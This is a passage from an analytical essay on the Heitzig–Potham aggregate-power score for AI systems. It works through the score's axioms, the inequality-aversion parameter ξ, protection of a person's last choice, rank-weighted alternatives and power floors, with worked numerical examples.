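If the first member gives that vote to the second instead, the two swap places. If the committee goes from 49, 49 and 2 votes to 40, 40 and 20, the probabilities don't change, because passing a motion still takes two members, and any two are enough.

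Even when power has a natural unit, people may not be able to transfer it. A vote can pass unchanged from one person to another, but the power it carries depends on how everyone's votes combine. An AI system that redistributes formal authority would have to compute the effect on everyone's power, including that of people whose authority stays the same.

### Bits, options or goal probabilities

Transfers of power could be measured in probabilities of attaining a goal, much as voting power can be measured by the probability of deciding a vote. Goal probabilities seem at first to have an advantage over options and bits, because they can have a fixed total to share. If two people compete for a single place on a course, their chances of getting it add up to 1 however the organizer divides them.

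Suppose each of them has already attained one other goal. If the organizer gives the place to one outright, their option counts are 2 and 1. If a coin toss decides, each has 1 + (1/2)² = 1.25 options before the toss, at ζ = 2 and ignoring the discount. At ξ = 1 the coin toss scores worse, even though it divides the chances equally, because the reciprocals of the option counts add up to 1.6 instead of 1.5. The toss scores better only if ξ is above about 2.25.

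The reason is the exponent ζ, which makes a 50% chance of attaining a goal count as less than half an option. Heitzig and Potham adopt a reversed Pigou–Dalton principle for a single person's goals, so that moving probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases that person's power. For example, if someone's chances of attaining two goals change from 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.7, the goals' contribution to the option count rises from 0.45 to 0.53. This is meant to reward reliability, but the same exponent applies when people divide chances among themselves. If ζ were 1, both people would have 1.5 options before the toss, and the toss would be better at any ξ above 0.

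Summed probabilities and option counts can give opposite rankings of two people's power. Suppose one person is certain to attain either of two goals, while another is certain to attain one goal and has an even chance of attaining each of three others. The second person has the higher sum of probabilities, 2.5 against 2, but at ζ = 2 the first person has more options, 2 against 1.75. An equalizing transfer would therefore go from the second person to the first if the unit is probability, and from the first to the second if the unit is options. Anyone who wants reliability to count within a person's power has a good reason not to apply the Pigou–Dalton principle to probabilities.

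Measuring power in options or in bits gives the same ranking of who is stronger, since more options always means more bits, but the two measures differ on how much power has been transferred. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham called the logarithm that turns options into bits "somewhat arbitrary". In 2026, they derived it from an axiom about one person in two situations that don't affect each other. Someone with eight possible outcomes to choose from in one situation and four in the other has 8 × 4 = 32 combinations. If power is to be additive, the measure has to turn this product into a sum. The logarithm does this, since eight options are 3 bits, four are 2 bits, and 32 are 5 bits.

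This is a good reason to report one person's power in bits. It's a weaker reason for equalizing bits between people, because the axiom doesn't compare one person with another. Heitzig and Potham note that they can't require the same additivity of an aggregate over several people.

The five decisions about the building give a better argument for applying the principle to bits. If one person makes all five and the other none, they have 32 outcomes and 1, or 5 bits and 0. If they make three and two, the sum is still 5 bits, so an AI system that maximized this sum would have no reason to avoid moving every independent decision into one person's hands. The Pigou–Dalton principle rules out this score when applied to bits, but not when applied to options. For a designer who mainly worries about concentrated control over decisions, that is a strong reason to use bits.

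It also makes the transfer that eliminates 524,288 options look less absurd. If the person with 20 bits makes twenty independent yes-or-no decisions, giving up one bit means handing over one of those decisions, and the other person gets to decide something for the first time. The transfer is much harder to accept if the 20 bits come from a catalogue of about a million items, half of which are removed so that somebody else can choose between two things instead of having no choice. The option counts are the same in both cases, so a score that depends only on them must be the same for both.

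## How far do axioms narrow the choice?

An axiom here is a condition that every acceptable score has to meet. If several axioms together leave only one formula, anyone who rejects the formula has to reject at least one of the axioms, and axioms are often easier to argue about than formulas. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham used this method only in part. They derived a sum of transformed powers from a few conditions, then chose the transformation −2^(−ξI) from the types of function that economists use most often. In 2026, they derived the whole formula from nine axioms.

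| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P0, individualism | Aggregate power depends only on how much individual power people have. |
| P1, anonymity | It makes no difference who has which amount. |
| P2, monotonicity and continuity | If one person gains power and nobody else's changes, aggregate power rises, and it never jumps. |
| P3, independence | A person with the same power under both alternatives has no influence on which one ranks higher. |
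| P4, disempowerment focus | An additional person with unlimited power leaves aggregate power unchanged. |
| P5, delay invariance | Discounting all goal-attainment capabilities by the same factor changes no ranking. |
| P6, inequality aversion | The Pigou–Dalton principle holds for bits. |
| P7, limited trade-off | If two people are equally powerful, some losses to one of them outweigh any gain to the other. |
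| P8, composition additivity | If a lone person faces two unconnected situations, the aggregate is the sum of its values in each. |

P0 to P2 are common in welfare economics, but they do exclude some things. Because of P0, the score leaves out power that people have only as a group, such as tenants' power to force repairs by withholding rent together. (Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also count the collective power of every group.) P1 excludes weights that depend on a person's role, such as giving the user of an assistant more weight than a bystander.

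### From the axioms to the formula

The derivation, Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 4, begins with independence. If a choice affects only two people, or only some larger group, nobody else's power affects which outcome is better. The economist Gérard Debreu published a theorem in 1959 showing that such a ranking can always be expressed as a sum. Some function f transforms each person's power I, and the outcome with the larger sum of f(I) ranks higher.

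The theorem needs at least three people. With two, independence adds nothing to P2, because if one person is unaffected, the other's power determines the ranking anyway. P4 extends the result to two people, since it lets us add a third person with unlimited power without changing the score. P4 also makes f the same for every number of people and requires f to approach 0 as power grows without limit, so that a person with unlimited power contributes nothing.

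Delay invariance (P5) then restricts the shape of f. Suppose everyone has to wait 100 steps longer for everything they might want. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ζ = 2, this multiplies every option count by about 0.13, which lowers each person's power by about 2.9 bits. P5 requires every ranking to stay the same after such a loss.

One person's weight relative to another's can therefore depend only on how many bits apart they are. If a person with 1 bit has r times the weight per bit of a person with 2, a person with 20 bits must have r times the weight per bit of a person with 21. Apart from constants, this leaves three families of functions:

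- r below 1: f is a positive power of the option count, such as X itself.
- r equal to 1: f is the logarithm of the option count, which is the number of bits.
- r above 1: f is −X^(−ξ) with ξ above 0, and r equals 2^ξ.

Either P6 or P7 is now enough to leave only the last family. Moving a bit from a stronger person to a weaker one lowers the sum of options and leaves the sum of bits unchanged, so only the last family satisfies P6. Only negative powers have a ceiling, so P7 rules out the other two families, where a large enough gain makes up for any loss.

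P8 determines the outer function that turns the sum into P. When a lone person faces two unconnected situations, the terms 2^(−ξI) multiply but P has to add, so the outer function must be a logarithm. The logarithm doesn't change how P ranks distributions at one moment, but it matters when the AI system combines P over time and over uncertain outcomes.

The axioms thus fix the form −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), up to the unit of measurement. They require ξ to be above 0, which means an Atkinson parameter ε above 1 on option counts, but they don't otherwise restrict the size of ξ.

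### An all-powerful newcomer

Heitzig and Potham use P6 or P7 to complete their derivation, but P4 is enough. This follows from two steps of their proof, though they don't point it out. P4 requires f to approach 0 as power grows, which rules out two of the three families that satisfy delay invariance, because those two grow without limit. The table shows what happens when a third person joins two people who have 3 bits each.

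| Sum | Two people | Newcomer with 10 bits | Newcomer with 20 bits | Newcomer with unlimited power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 16 | 1,040 | 1,048,592 | unlimited |
| Bits | 6 | 16 | 26 | unlimited |
| −1/X (ξ = 1) | −0.25 | −0.25098 | −0.250001 | −0.25 |

No outer function can fix the first two rows. If the newcomer's contribution has no upper limit, it eventually outweighs everyone else's, so the score approaches the same value however much power the other two have. P0 to P5 therefore lead to the sum of −2^(−ξI) and its ranking, so both inequality aversion and limited trade-off follow from them. P8 is needed only for the outer logarithm.

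A critic who rejects inequality aversion in bits but keeps P4 does not change the result, even though that axiom seems to be the moral core of the list. Removing P4 changes little for a fixed population of at least three, because P6 or P7 then selects the same family. However, nothing would then link populations of different sizes, so ξ could be 1 for three people and 2 for four.

P6 and P7 are also equivalent once we accept P0 to P3 and P5, even though P6 looks mild and P7 looks severe. The equivalence depends on P5, delay invariance. For example, scoring people by the square root of their bits satisfies P6 but violates P5. Under this score, if two people have 4 bits each and one drops to 1, the other can make up for it by reaching 9 bits, and a large enough gain can always make up for a loss. No score that satisfies both independence and P5 can combine inequality aversion in bits with unlimited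 compensation.

P4 suits someone who reads P as a measure of disempowerment. An agency's count of households without clean water, for example, doesn't change when a household with a good well moves into the district. Heitzig and Potham defend their approach on similar grounds. Their main worry is that people lose power, so they want strong inequality aversion and give the most powerful people zero weight in the limit. That reason alone supports a weaker condition than P4. With square roots, the weight per bit also falls towards zero as power grows, but the score has no ceiling. A vanishing weight implies a ceiling only when combined with independence and delay invariance.

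Someone who values power for its own sake would reject P4, since a powerful newcomer who harms nobody is then a gain. So would someone who objects to large gaps between people as such, for whom the newcomer makes things worse. (If the newcomer restricts what others can do, their individual power falls and P registers it. P4 concerns only the case in which everyone else keeps the power they had.)

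### More people, less aggregate power

P2 requires less power to count as worse than more, so if adding an all-powerful person leaves the score unchanged, adding anyone else must lower it. For n people with w bits each, the formula gives P = ξw − log₂ n. Every doubling of the population therefore lowers P by 1, and everyone needs 1/ξ additional bits to offset this. Each person needs twice as many options at ξ = 1, about a thousand times as many at ξ = 0.1, and 7 percent more at ξ = 10. A designer who lowers ξ to be less strict about inequality thus also increases the power each person must gain to offset population growth.

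The consequences depend on whether the AI system keeps people on its list after they die. Suppose three people have 3 bits each and ξ is 1, so that P is 1.42. If one of them dies and the system drops them from the list, P rises to 2. If they stay on the list with 0 bits, P falls to −0.32. Heitzig and Potham's model has a fixed set of people, which fits keeping the dead person on the list and makes a death a serious loss.

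Births raise the same question. If a future person is on the list from the start with 0 bits, their birth can only raise P, but if they join the list at birth, the birth lowers P however good their prospects are. The axioms don't determine which list to use, and Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise when the approach is used on a very large scale.

Averaging the terms 2^(−ξI) instead of adding them would remove the penalty for having more people, since n people with w bits each would then score ξw for any n. But the average violates P4, because adding an all-powerful person would improve it. Removing the weakest person from the list would also improve it.

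### Weighting people by rank

Other formulas besides generalized means also range from the sum to the minimum. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, studied formulas that rank people from weakest to strongest and give each rank a fixed weight. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Putting all the weight on the weakest person gives the minimum, as *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes for two agents with weights 1 and 0.

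The S-Gini is a version with one parameter, ρ (rho). Its score is the expected power of the weakest person in a random sample of ρ people, where the same person can be drawn more than once. *(U,V)-Ordering and a Duality Theorem for Risk Aversion and Lorenz-type Orderings* (2011) calls it the most popular formula of its type and notes that ρ = 2 corresponds to the classical Gini index. For three people with 0, 2 and 4 bits, the score is 2 bits at ρ = 1, 1.11 at ρ = 2 and 0.03 at ρ = 10.

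Rank-based formulas violate independence. At ρ = 2, three people have weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, starting with the weakest. Suppose an AI system can either leave two of them with 2 and 3 bits or move them to 1 and 5, without affecting the third.

| Power of the unaffected person | Score for 2 and 3 bits | Score for 1 and 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10 bits | 3.22 | 3.33 |

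Which action is better depends on where the unaffected person ranks in power. The other two people's weights are in the ratio 3 to 1 if the unaffected person is the weakest, and 5 to 3 if that person is the strongest. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the same answer in both cases for any value of ξ.

Aversion to inequality doesn't by itself require independence. Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett (1973), in *Notes on the measurement of inequality*, spelled out a theorem that *Measures of inequality* credits to the mathematicians Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya. The theorem shows that, for any formula that treats people alike, the Pigou–Dalton principle is equivalent to Schur-convexity for measures of inequality, or Schur-concavity for scores in which higher is better. Either property means that blending a distribution with reshuffled copies of itself never makes it worse. For example, blending 0, 2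 and 4 bits in equal parts with 4, 2 and 0 gives 2, 2 and 2.

A rank-weighted sum has this property if weaker people get larger weights. A sum of f(I) has it if each additional bit raises f by less than the one before. Heitzig and Potham use the result this way in their proof. *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) points out that a welfare function can satisfy the principle without being a sum of separate terms for each person.

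P4 and P7 exclude the S-Gini too, because the strongest person's weight never reaches zero and a large enough gain can make up for any loss. But a mixed formula satisfies both. We order people from weakest to strongest, multiply their terms 2^(−ξI) by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, add the results and take −log₂ of the sum. An all-powerful newcomer comes last and adds nothing to the sum. Taking the same number of bits from everyone multiplies the sum by a constant, which doesn't change how distributions are ranked. The formula also satisfies the other axioms, except for independence. Without P3, then, a designer would have to choose a second parameter, the rate at which the weights fall.

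The best argument for independence is that an assistant scheduling meetings shouldn't have to know how powerful people on another continent are. Heitzig and Potham (2025) also give a computational reason, that the system can estimate a sum from a random sample of people. This second reason doesn't count against the S-Gini, whose value at ρ = 2 is an average over random pairs of people and so can also be estimated from a sample. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) makes this kind of sampling an axiom and builds more general indices from samples of three or more.

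One argument against independence is that power is partly relative. If being near the bottom of a society is bad in itself, other people's positions matter even when they don't change. Rank-based formulas keep a limited form of independence that fits this view. When all the distributions being compared put people in the same order, an unaffected person doesn't influence which distribution ranks higher. *Higher-order Gini indices* contains a related axiom, under which the measure is additive only for distributions that put people in the same order.

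Wei (2026), in *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism*, also applies independence to Lorenz curves, which show what share of the total the weakest 10 percent hold, the weakest 20 percent, and so on. If one curve ranks above another, it must still do so after we average both with any third curve. Wei imposes this condition on two kinds of average, one of the shares at each percentage of people and the other of the percentages of people at each share. Together with continuity and a preference for curves that are nowhere lower, the two conditions leave only the ranking by the Gini index. If we require independence only for averages of shares, many other rankings remain.

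The axioms in Wei's theorem leave no parameter free. The theorem is recent and comes from a single-author preprint, and others still have to check its long proof. It also concerns only shares, so an AI system can't use it to choose between three people with 1 bit each and three people with 10 bits each. It does show that "independence" can either lead to a rank-based formula or rule one out, depending on what independence is applied to.

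### The same aversion at every level

Delay invariance requires ξ to be a single number, the same at every level of power. At ξ = 1, a person with no choice has twice the weight per bit of a person with two options, so a person with a million options must also have twice the weight per bit of a person with two million. Many people would care about the first inequality and hardly at all about the second. A designer who sets ξ to 3 to protect the weakest also gives the person with a million options eight times the weight per bit of the person with two million, though both have more options than they could ever use. This ratio makes a difference only when a choice leaves the weak unaffected, because otherwise the much larger weights of the weak dominate the score.

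The square-root score can reverse a ranking when everybody loses the same number of bits. It ranks 16 and 1 bits above 6 and 6 (5 to 4.90), but if everybody loses one bit, it ranks 15 and 0 below 5 and 5 (3.87 to 4.47). The gap in the unequal pair is still 15 bits, but one person now has no choice, and the score favours the worse-off more strongly near that point. One could reasonably want an AI system to do the same, but P5 forbids it.

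Heitzig and Potham justify P5 by arguing that a change that applies to everyone should not alter the system's priorities. In the 2026 version, the change is a delay. In the 2025 version, it is an additional uncertainty that multiplies everyone's chances of attaining their goals by the same factor. The argument is convincing for small changes, and P5 keeps the ranking from depending on details of the model such as an extra time step. But a long delay brings everyone closer to having no choice. Whether equality then becomes more urgent is a moral question, and adopting P5 settles it in advance.

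The 2026 axiom, P5, also has a technical gap that Heitzig and Potham don't discuss. They require every state of the world to fulfil at least one of each person's possible goals, so at least one capability is always 1. But P5 concerns situations in which every capability is a discounted copy of another one, and therefore below 1. No such situation meets their requirement, so the axiom, read literally, excludes nothing.

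Other formulas then satisfy all nine axioms. One example is P = 1/Σ(1/(1 + I)) − 1, which for a fixed number of people ranks distributions by the harmonic mean of bits after adding one bit to everyone. P rises when anyone gains power and when a transfer of bits makes people more equal. Adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged, and when there is only one person, P equals that person's bits. The formula isn't delay-invariant in the intended sense, because its aversion to a gap of a given size weakens as people become more powerful.

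The gap looks repairable. The axiom could directly require that subtracting the same number of bits from everyone never changes a ranking, and the three families would follow as before. It would then have to be defended as a claim about power, since it would no longer be about delays. Alternatively, the requirement on goals could return to its 2025 form, in which every possible course of events must eventually fulfil some goal. That form allows situations in which nobody has attained anything yet, and therefore negative power. The proof already assumes that negative power is possible, because it lets individual power take any real value.

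### Why ξ stays free

All nine axioms hold for ξ = 0.01 and for ξ = 20. At 0.01, a person with no choice has 7 percent more weight per bit than a person with a thousand options. At 20, a person with one bit less power than another has a million times the weight. The axioms exclude a plain sum of bits, but they allow scores that almost never conflict with it in practice.

Research on fairness in machine learning reaches a similar result. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) reviews the standard argument in welfare economics, which also derives a sum from the independence of unaffected people. The argument's counterpart to delay invariance is the requirement that multiplying everyone's benefit by the same factor changes no ranking. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) derives the generalized means by a related argument and allows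 every exponent p below 1. Heitzig and Potham measure transfers in bits, so their axioms allow a narrower range, every p below 0 on option counts.

A stronger invariance axiom can determine the exponent completely, but it also removes the aversion to inequality. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) discusses zero independence, which requires a ranking to stay the same when each person's scale is shifted, even by different amounts. Among rankings that respect everyone's gains, only the plain sum satisfies it. Delay invariance leaves room for aversion to inequality because it requires the ranking to stay the same only when everyone's scale shifts by the same amount.

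Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their axioms may seem to be "extreme desiderata", mainly because the resulting score can protect a person's last choice so strongly. They believe that minimal individual rights can justify this. But the axioms alone guarantee very little protection. P7 requires only that some loss be too large to compensate, and for two equally powerful people that loss is 1/ξ bits. This is one bit at ξ = 1 but 100 bits at ξ = 0.01, and nobody who starts with less than 100 bits could lose that much. If P7 specified the size of the loss, it would also set a lower limit for ξ.

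## Can protecting a minimum of control fix the value?

Only one argument in the research on aggregate power leads to a specific value of ξ. Heitzig and Potham (2025) set ξ to 1 to protect what they call a person's last binary choice. At that value, if someone goes from two options to one, no gain to one other person who starts with at least two options can make up for the loss.

The proof is short. At ξ = 1, an outcome ranks higher the smaller the sum of everyone's 1/X. Two people with two options each contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the first person keeps only one option, that person alone contributes 1. The second person's contribution shrinks as their options multiply but always stays above zero, so the sum ends up above 1 and the outcome ranks lower. (If the second person starts with no choice at all, the initial sum is 1.5, and giving them three options lowers it to 1.33. The score accepts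 that trade.)

In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham's Corollary 4.1 extends the result to k other people with 1 bit each. Before the loss, each of the k + 1 people contributes 2^(−ξ). Afterwards, the person without a choice contributes 1, and the others each contribute more than zero, however much they gain. The outcome is therefore worse whenever (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) is at most 1, which means k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

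| ξ | Number of others whose gains can never make up for the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion |

The table's limit is exact. With one more person than it allows, one person's loss of their last choice is outweighed if each of the others goes from two options to five. At ξ = 1, three people with two options each contribute 1.5 in total. If one of them drops to a single option and the other two rise to five, the total falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, which improves the score. Three extra options for each of two people can therefore outweigh one person's last choice, although no gain to a single person can, however large.

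The argument yields a lower limit for ξ, since every higher value protects the last choice at least as well. The list of design choices in the 2025 version therefore sets a minimum of 1 for ξ and gives 1 as an example. The limit depends on how many people the choice should be protected from. To protect it from everyone else in a group of n people with 1 bit each, ξ must be at least log₂ n. That is 3 in a team of eight, about 20 in a city of a million, and about 33 for the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today.

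At ξ = 33, the rule is almost maximin. Suppose one person has two options and 8.3 billion others have 16 each. An action that raises the first person's power by a hundred-billionth of a bit and halves everyone else's options would improve the score.

### The power of everyone else

The corollary assumes that the others also have just 1 bit. If they each have w bits, with w > 1, they contribute less to the sum, so their gains can lower it by less. The first person's loss raises their contribution by 1 − 2^(−ξ), and k others can lower theirs by at most k × 2^(−ξw). No gain to the others makes up for the loss if k ≤ 2^(ξw) − 2^(ξ(w−1)).

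| Power of each of the others | Number of others the last choice is safe from at ξ = 1 | ξ needed to make it safe from 8.3 billion others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 | 33 |
| 5 bits | 16 | 6.6 |
| 10 bits | 512 | 3.3 |
| 20 bits | 524,288 | 1.7 |
| 34 bits | about 8.6 billion | 1 |

A person's last choice is therefore much safer when their neighbors are powerful than when their neighbors have hardly any power. This makes sense for a score that gives more weight to the weak, because gains to weak neighbors are urgent too, but less sense for a guarantee, which people would need most where everyone has little control.

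It also means that 33 is far too high if most people have many options, and that 1 could already be enough. To find out, a designer would need to know how many bits people have, which nobody has measured.

### The same protection at every level

The calculation doesn't depend on the lost bit being the last one. If k + 1 people have 20 bits each and one of them drops to 19, every term in the sum is smaller than in the last-bit case by the same factor, so the bound is again k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, if two people have about a million options each and one of them loses half, leaving more than 500,000, no gain to the other can make up for the loss.

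Because of delay invariance, the formula protects equally powerful people against losing a given fraction of their options equally well whether they have two options or two million. When a person's options fall from a to b, the bound is k ≤ (a/b)^ξ − 1, so the value of ξ depends on which loss we decide to rule out.

| Loss that no gain may outweigh | ξ needed against one equally powerful person | ξ needed against a thousand |
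|---|---|---|
| From 4 options to 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| From 3 options to 1 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| From 2 options to 1 | 1 | 10 |
| From 3 options to 2 | 1.7 | 17 |
| From 10 options to 9 | 6.6 | 66 |

The value 1 comes from choosing the third row and the middle column. Losing one's only binary choice is a natural starting case, but a designer who worried about people going from three options to two would get 1.7 by the same reasoning.

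To protect a minimum in particular, a score must become less averse to inequality as people become more powerful. One such score adds one bit to everyone and takes the harmonic mean, though it violates delay invariance. A person with I bits contributes 1/(1 + I) to a sum that should be small. Two people with 1 bit each contribute 1 in total, and a person with no choice contributes 1 alone, so if one of the two loses their last bit, no gain to the other can make up for it, as at ξ = 1. But if two people have 20 bits each and one drops to 19, the other can make up for it by reaching about 21.1 bits.

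Heitzig and Potham's formula protects a person's last choice only against a loss that is certain, because the AI system judges actions by their expected results. Suppose two people have two options each, and an action would permanently give one of them an enormous number of options but have a 90 percent chance of taking away the other's last choice. If ξ and the parameters for time and uncertainty are all 1, the system adds the reciprocals of the two people's numbers of options and prefers the lower expected sum. Leaving things alone gives 1. The action gives about 1 with probability 0.9 and about 0.5 with probability 0.1, an average of 0.95, so the system takes the risk. At ξ = 10, it would do so only if the chance of the loss were below 1 in 1,023.

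### Rights and exchange rates

In both versions, Heitzig and Potham connect protecting the last choice to the idea of minimal individual rights, citing Pattanaik and Suzumura's *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* (1996). That article models a system of rights as a game form, which specifies what each person may do and what results from each combination of actions. In the model, people have preferences over outcomes combined with the mechanisms that produce them, so someone can prefer wearing a blue shirt by choice to wearing it on orders.

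Later work with other co-authors specifies what a minimum of rights would contain. In *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) call a procedure for assigning rights minimally libertarian if it gives everyone complete autonomy in purely personal matters, such as whether to wear a blue shirt or a red one.

An older formulation comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, presents it as a condition on collective choice under which each person gets their way over at least one pair of alternatives. If they prefer the first, society must not choose the second while the first is available, whatever anyone else prefers. Sen's minimal version requires this for only two people.

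No amount of gain to other people can outweigh these rights. A person may wear blue even if everyone else in the world wants them to wear red. With a finite ξ, by contrast, the gains of enough people always outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. At ξ = 1 and with 1 bit each, two people are enough.

The rights also concern particular matters, whereas the option count ignores which choice a person has. Suppose somebody can decide only which of two outfits to wear. If an AI system takes over that decision and lets them choose between two colors for a neighbor's door instead, they still have two options and 1 bit of power, but they now control somebody else's personal matter instead of their own.

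The idea of minimal rights supports measuring what people can decide instead of how satisfied they are, and the option count does that. It is also a good reason to protect some choices very strongly. But it doesn't lead to ξ = 1 or to any other finite value.

### Many small gains against one large loss

One could respond by raising ξ until small gains to many people never outweigh one person's large loss. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proved in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) that this has a high price. Their theorem concerns people who believe that tiny gains to the well-off, however many of them benefit, can't justify a much larger loss to the worst-off. Anyone who believes this and accepts replication invariance has to accept maximin. (Replication invariance requires the ranking to stay the same if we replace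 every person with the same number of copies.)

A numerical example shows how the two beliefs lead to this conclusion. Suppose a society has one weak person and a thousand strong people, who remain better off than the weak person throughout. We assume that a gain of 1 unit for a weak person is worth a loss of 0.01 units for every strong person, however many strong people there are.

1. Copy the society a million times, so that it has a million weak people and a billion strong ones.
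2. Give one weak person 1 unit and take 0.01 from every strong person. By assumption, this makes things no worse.
3. Repeat this until a hundred different weak people have gained 1 unit each. Every strong person has now lost 1 unit.
4. Share the hundred units among all million weak people, so that each has gained 0.0001. By the Pigou–Dalton principle, this is an improvement.
5. Undo the copying. By replication invariance, a gain of 0.0001 for one weak person justifies a loss of 1 unit for each of a thousand strong people.

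We could make the gain as small and the number of losers as large as we like. Fleurbaey and Tungodden distinguish the tyranny of aggregation, where enough tiny gains can justify ruining somebody, from the tyranny of non-aggregation, where a tiny gain for the worst-off can justify great losses for any number of others.

Heitzig and Potham's formula satisfies replication invariance, because copying everyone multiplies all the sums by the same number. It also satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle in bits. Therefore, for any finite ξ, enough small gains can outweigh a last choice. The next table shows both sides of the dilemma for a person with two options and others with 1,024 options each. The middle column gives the number of others who must gain ten options each to outweigh the first person's last choice. The right-hand column gives the number of others who can each lose half their options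 before their losses outweigh a gain of 0.01 bits for the first person.

| ξ | Small gains that outweigh a last choice | Large losses that a small gain outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 53,000 | 3 |
| 2 | about 41 million | about 1,200 |
| 3 | about 33 billion | about 395,000 |

At ξ = 3, the system would not take away the person's last choice in this way, even to benefit all of humanity. But it would also halve the options of hundreds of thousands of people to give that person one percent of a bit. The dilemma is less absolute than the theorem suggests because, with a finite population, a designer can use the calculation to look for a value of ξ at which they judge both tradeoffs bearable.

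In a questionnaire study by Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (2010), a majority of participants rejected both tyrannies. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, by Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, explores moral theories that favor the worse-off without giving them absolute priority.

One way to avoid this problem is to give up replication invariance. A designer who sets ξ to log₂ n to protect a last choice from everyone in the group does this, perhaps without noticing. Adding people whom a decision doesn't affect could then change which action is right, because ξ increases with n.

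### A floor under everyone's power

A designer could also guarantee a minimum directly by forbidding any action that leaves somebody with less than a fixed amount of power. The system would choose among the remaining actions by aggregate power, as before. With a floor of 1 bit, no gain to others could justify taking away a person's last choice, but a drop from 20 bits to 19 could still be traded against other people's gains. The value of ξ could then be low, since the floor would already protect the minimum.

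Long and Martinet (2016) propose a criterion of this kind for economic development. It sets floors or ceilings on measurable quantities and treats them as minimal rights of every generation. Long and Martinet choose the levels by taking into account how much each right would reduce welfare. This is a sensible way to set a floor, though it brings back the trade-off between the weakest and everyone else. The designer makes that trade-off once, when setting the level, rather than leaving the system to make it in each decision.

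The floor is hard to set for power. In the meeting-room case, a floor of 2 bits forbids the assistant to book the rooms ahead and a floor of 1 bit allows it, so people who disagreed about ξ would now disagree about the floor. One bit may also mean very little, since a prisoner who can stand in any of 16 places in a cell has 4 bits if each place counts as a goal.

The number of bits also depends on the model. If the model splits every goal into two variants that a person can attain equally well, everyone gains one bit although nothing in their lives has changed. A ranking by aggregate power stays the same, because it depends only on differences in bits. But a floor of 1 bit would stop protecting anything, because even a person who can attain only one of the original goals would now count as having two options.

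A list of protected matters, such as clothing or marriage, would avoid that problem. But Heitzig and Potham want the system to rely as little as possible on understanding what goals mean, and they point out that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. Rights on such a list can also conflict. In an example from Gotoh and colleagues, a smoker claims the right to smoke in a shared space and a non-smoker claims the right to clean air. No action can satisfy both, so somebody has to decide who gets the right.

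A numerical floor can also be impossible to meet, for instance when some people are already below it and the system can't help them all. Suppose the floor is 1 bit and three people have 0, 0.9 and 0.9 bits. The system can either raise the two stronger people to 1 bit each or raise the weakest to 0.9. The first action leaves one person below the floor, with a total shortfall of 1 bit. The second leaves all three below it, but the total shortfall is only 0.3 bits. Counting the people below the floor favors the first action, while adding up the shortfalls favors the second. The designer therefore needs a further rule for how much more a large shortfall counts than a small one.

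Even when the system can meet the floor, doing so may impose enormous losses on others. If the only way to raise one person from 0.99 bits to 1 is to reduce a million people from 20 bits to 1, a strict floor requires it. Almost any action also carries some small risk of pushing someone below the floor. A rule that allowed no such risk would forbid nearly everything, so the designer has to set an acceptable probability of falling below the floor as well as the floor's level.

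Heitzig and Potham also consider using their measure as a constraint, so that the system may pursue some other aim provided that long-term aggregate power doesn't fall. They note that such a constraint might be impossible to satisfy. It also protects only the aggregate, so at ξ = 1 the system could still permanently take one person's last choice if two others went from two options to five.

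## Which moral reasons bear on the degree of aversion?

If neither axioms nor the protection of a last choice can determine ξ, a designer has to ask why unequal power is bad. People give several answers, which support very different values of ξ, and one supports no value at all.

### What extra options are worth

One answer is that extra options are worth less to people who already have many. A designer who cared only about the total worth of everyone's options would then have a reason to create new ones for the weak, much as Dalton argued for incomes.

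On this view, the right ξ depends on how quickly the worth of each extra option falls as a person has more of them. If every doubling of options is worth the same, the total worth is the sum of bits, so a designer who accepts this needs some further reason to set ξ clearly above 0. This argument alone supports ξ = 1 only if going from two options to four is worth twice as much as going from four to eight.

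Such a claim can be right if a menu is worth as much as its best item. Suppose each option has a value that the AI system doesn't know, and the person always picks the best one. If the values lie evenly between 0 and 1, the best of X options is worth X/(X + 1) on average, which is 0.5 for one option, 0.67 for two and 0.97 for 32. On long menus the best item falls short of 1 by about 1/X, and the aggregate at ξ = 1 adds up exactly these terms. If the values have a different distribution, ξ changes too:

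| Values of the options | Worth of the best item on a long menu | Matching ξ |
|---|---|---|
| No upper limit, with rare but enormous values | grows like a power of X | between −1 and 0 |
| No upper limit, with an exponential tail | grows like log X | 0 |
| Upper limit, with values thinning out evenly towards it | falls short of the limit by about 1/√X | 0.5 |
| Upper limit, with values evenly spread | falls short by about 1/X | 1 |
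| Upper limit, with many values just below it | falls short by about 1/X² in one such case | 2 |

So ξ = 1 is reasonable if there is a limit to how good an option can be and options near the limit are fairly common. But the match fails on short menus, where the choice of ξ matters most. In the meeting-room case, evenly spread values give a total of 1.64 for booking the rooms and 1.60 for leaving the calendar alone, but ξ = 1 ranks booking lower.

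Diminishing worth is also only a tendency. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit points out that resources sometimes bring greater benefits to people who are already better off. Access to a laboratory, for example, is worth more to a chemist than to somebody who can't use it. A system that doesn't infer individual goals can't identify these exceptions, so it has to go by the average. That is a fair defense of the argument, but nobody has measured the average.

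### Priority for people with less power

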